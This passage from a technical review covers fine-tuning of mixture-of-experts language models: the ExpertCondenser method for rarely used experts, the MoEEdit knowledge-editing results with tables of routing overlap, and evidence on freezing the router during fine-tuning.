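An expert's weight changes only if its score changes relative to the average score. The formula uses softmax weights over all the experts and omits the top-k cut-off, so it does not capture the jump that occurs when the set of selected experts changes.

### Keeping rarely used experts

Fine-tuning trains experts unevenly, because an expert that runs on 1% of the tokens gets about a tenth as many updates as one that runs on 10%. As routing changes during fine-tuning, tokens may also stop reaching the rarely used experts whose knowledge is relevant to them.

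He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, argue that rarely used experts matter. When they removed the least used quarter of the experts, the average score on seven maths tests fell from 77.9% to 64.5% for gpt-oss-20b and from 79.7% to 69.4% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

The earlier pruning results weaken this evidence. MESA removed a quarter of gpt-oss-20b's experts without lowering its maths score, and pruning by traffic deleted a super expert from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Some of the loss that He and colleagues attribute to rarely used experts in general may come from one or two unusual experts.

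Their fine-tuning method, ExpertCondenser, works as follows:

1. It picks two experts in each layer, called condenser experts, and runs them on every token. Unlike ordinary shared experts, they still have their outputs scaled by the router's weights.
2. It fills the remaining places by top-k routing, using each expert's score plus a bias that affects only the choice.
3. It trains without a load-balancing penalty.

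He and colleagues expect the condenser experts to absorb information that would otherwise stay scattered over many rarely used experts, because the condensers receive a training signal from every token. How the method chooses condensers is hard to follow, since according to the paper the bias falls for experts that matter less to the task, yet the experts with the lowest biases become condensers.

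To measure routing changes, He and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the routing weights before and after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning and DenseMixer, a rival method, changed the weights considerably. ExpertCondenser barely changed them but altered the layers' outputs more than the other methods did. He and colleagues plot these results but don't give the values. The KL divergence may understate how much the selection of experts changes, because in Qwen1.5-MoE two of the four expert slots go to the condensers regardless of the routing scores.

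The table gives average test scores. ESFT trains only the most heavily used experts, while DenseMixer runs all the experts during training so that the router gets a training signal about each one.

| Model and training data | Ordinary | ESFT | DenseMixer | ExpertCondenser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE, maths | 65.2 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | 65.3 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
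| gpt-oss-20b, maths | 80.1 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, long reasoning | 66.3 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| OLMoE, commonsense | 68.2 | 64.4 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, commonsense | 76.8 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 80.6 |

ExpertCondenser scores highest in every row, 1 to 3 points above DenseMixer. The condenser experts aren't always the main source of its gains. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it gained 7.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, of which 5.1 came from dropping the load-balancing penalty and only 1.9 from the condensers. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the condensers added 4.0 of the 7.0 points gained.

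ExpertCondenser did little to reduce forgetting when He and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE on commonsense questions and tested it on maths. The average maths score fell from 17.8% to 11.9% with ExpertCondenser and to 11.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. After general instruction tuning, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 33.1% on maths with ExpertCondenser and 31.5% without it. If the method preserved scattered knowledge, it should also reduce forgetting in other subjects, so these small differences suggest that it mostly helps a model learn the new task.

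Mixing general examples into the training data may protect other abilities better. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), experts trained on one domain alone lost much of their general ability, but experts whose training data also included general examples kept it.

### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without retraining the whole model. It should not change unrelated answers, but an edit to an expert can reroute unrelated text in the same way that fine-tuning can.

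Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B in batches of 50, then compared the experts chosen before and after, using the same overlap measure as the noise tests on Granite. The table gives the overlap in layers 11 to 40 on prompts about unedited facts, the share of edits that worked, and the score on unrelated facts.

| Method | Overlap | Edits that worked | Unrelated facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
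| No editing | 100% | 13.3% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 25–31% | 80.7% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a size limit | 49–53% | 82.4% | 71.5% |
| AdaLoRA | 16–27% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| UnKE | 42–50% | 89.3% | 48.2% |
| MoEEdit | 87–90% | 99.3% | 81.0% |

After fine-tuning on new facts, the model selected different experts for more than half of the eight places per token, even on unrelated text. With MoEEdit, the method proposed in the same study, about one expert changed for every two tokens.

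MoEEdit collects prompts whose answers should stay the same and records the vector that reaches the last matrix of each expert, which is the matrix it edits. It then removes from each update any part that acts on the directions those vectors span. For example, if the recorded vectors all point along the first of two coordinates, an update of (0.3, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5). The expert's output on those prompts doesn't change, so later routers receive the same input as before.

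This step explains only part of the stability. Without it, the overlap was still about 73%, well above every other method, so much of the lead must come from how MoEEdit calculates the updates. The harm also depends on more than overlap. UnKE and size-limited fine-tuning changed the routes by similar amounts, but UnKE did far more damage to unrelated facts (48.2% against 71.5%).

MoEEdit also did less well on gpt-oss-20b, where 95.9% of its edits worked but only 44.1% carried over to rephrased questions, compared with 58.4% for plain fine-tuning.

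### Freezing the router or training it

Many developers freeze the router during fine-tuning. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes this as a key part of efficient fine-tuning, because a small, specialised dataset could badly disrupt the routing learned in pretraining. But in the language model comparisons described earlier, freezing the router raised or lowered accuracy by little more than a point.

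A clearer difference appears outside language. *Fine-Tuning a Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential for Oxygen Plasma Interactions with WS2* (2026) tests freezing the router for the first 10 passes over the data, in a model that routes its inputs to experts and predicts the energies of atoms and the forces on them. Freezing the router seemed to help with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. In full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, it gave larger errors at every dataset size.

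One possible reason is that LoRA keeps the experts close to those the router was trained with, while full training changes them enough that the old routes no longer suit them. ExpertCondenser is a partial counterexample, since it scored highest even though it changed the layers' outputs the most and barely moved the routing weights.

Freezing other parts of the model can also hurt performance. *MoFE* (2025) froze the feed-forward networks, including the experts, in small models built from TinyLlama. Training took less than half as long even with only two experts, but full fine-tuning usually gave better scores. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, freezing the layers that all the experts share worked for pretraining but failed in later training. Reinforcement learning on maths problems made no progress with those layers frozen.
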